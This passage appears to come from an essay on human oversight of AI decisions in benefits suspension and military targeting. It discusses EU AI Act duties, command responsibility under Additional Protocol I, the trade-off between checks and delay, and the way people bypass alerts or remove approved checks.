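If the invented agency were in the EU, its AI agent would probably count as high-risk. The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for public authorities to use in assessing eligibility for essential benefits, or in granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. According to European Commission guidance, software that only recommends which official should assess an application falls outside this category. A simple rule that suspends every flagged claim might not be an AI system, since the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

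Under Article 26(4), an organisation that uses a high-risk system must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for benefits systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, although some systems already in use have longer to comply. The agency chooses its vendor and the search period, so it presumably controls at least part of the vendor's input. Flight records that omit journeys across a land border are a plausible example of unrepresentative data.

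The article does not specify who may make an entry, and it does not expressly require each entry to be accurate. A representative dataset can still contain the wrong address for one family. Article 26(2) gives some further protection by requiring the people who oversee the system to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that gave a complicated check to untrained temporary staff, or dropped the check because those staff could not do it, might struggle to meet that requirement.

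In war, a commander who delegates an input permission can remain responsible for how her subordinates use it. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a subordinate's violation does not excuse superiors who knew about it, or had information from which they should have known, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent violations and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but customary law contains a similar rule.

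A commander therefore cannot avoid responsibility by letting a lieutenant enter the names. If logs that reach her show thousands of entries and hardly any checks, a court might conclude that she had enough information to act. But command responsibility depends on a subordinate's violation, and an honest mistake about a target is not always a war crime. A wrong entry made in good faith may leave nobody criminally responsible, even if it kills people, so armed forces need their own rules for that case.

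### Delay, extra signatures and workarounds

Additional checks can cause deaths when somebody has to act quickly. An article on The Cove, a professional development site for the Australian Army, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike on a target that an ally's AI system has recommended. His legal adviser has 30 seconds to respond. The officer has no procedure to follow and has to invent one. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard such a commander must meet.

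A check is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. If 10% of entries are wrong and a check catches 80% of those, checking 100 entries stops eight wrong ones and delays 90 correct ones. The check is then worthwhile if a wrong entry does more than about 11 times as much harm as delaying a correct one. Bombing the wrong house would usually be that much worse than a delay, but waiting might do more harm if a missile is about to hit a city. The Cove suggests requiring a second authority for AI-recommended strikes above a certain threshold, within a time limit. An armed force can also vet most targets before the emergency begins, so there is less to check in the last 90 seconds.

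IMDA recommends that an agent not take an action when the people who must approve it are unreachable. This is a good default for suspending benefits, because a family should keep its income while the manager is away, but it would be dangerous for a system that orders an ambulance.

Requiring more signatures can also make each person less careful. Suppose a caseworker makes mistakes in 5% of her flags when she works alone. Once a colleague has to approve them, she relaxes and makes mistakes in 10%. If the colleague assumes she has been careful and catches only 40% of those mistakes, 6% of the flags are still wrong, which is more than when she worked alone. It is better to give the colleague a separate question. For example, the caseworker could establish whether the claimant has moved, while the colleague looks for evidence that the claimant has not. The record should name both people and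 what each of them checked.

People often bypass rules when they are under pressure. Senior US commanders reportedly bypassed software alerts about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. An organisation can set the software to block an entry until somebody resolves the alert, but people may then share passwords or enter a false reason. A legitimate emergency route gives them less reason to cheat. If staff use the emergency route every week, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow or has too few reviewers.

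A government board had approved HMRC's wider scheme after a pilot that included the early employment check. HMRC later removed that check. Its staff could do this by changing the procedure, without bypassing a rule, and HMRC did not have to tell the board. An approval should therefore list the checks it depends on and lapse automatically if anyone removes one of them.
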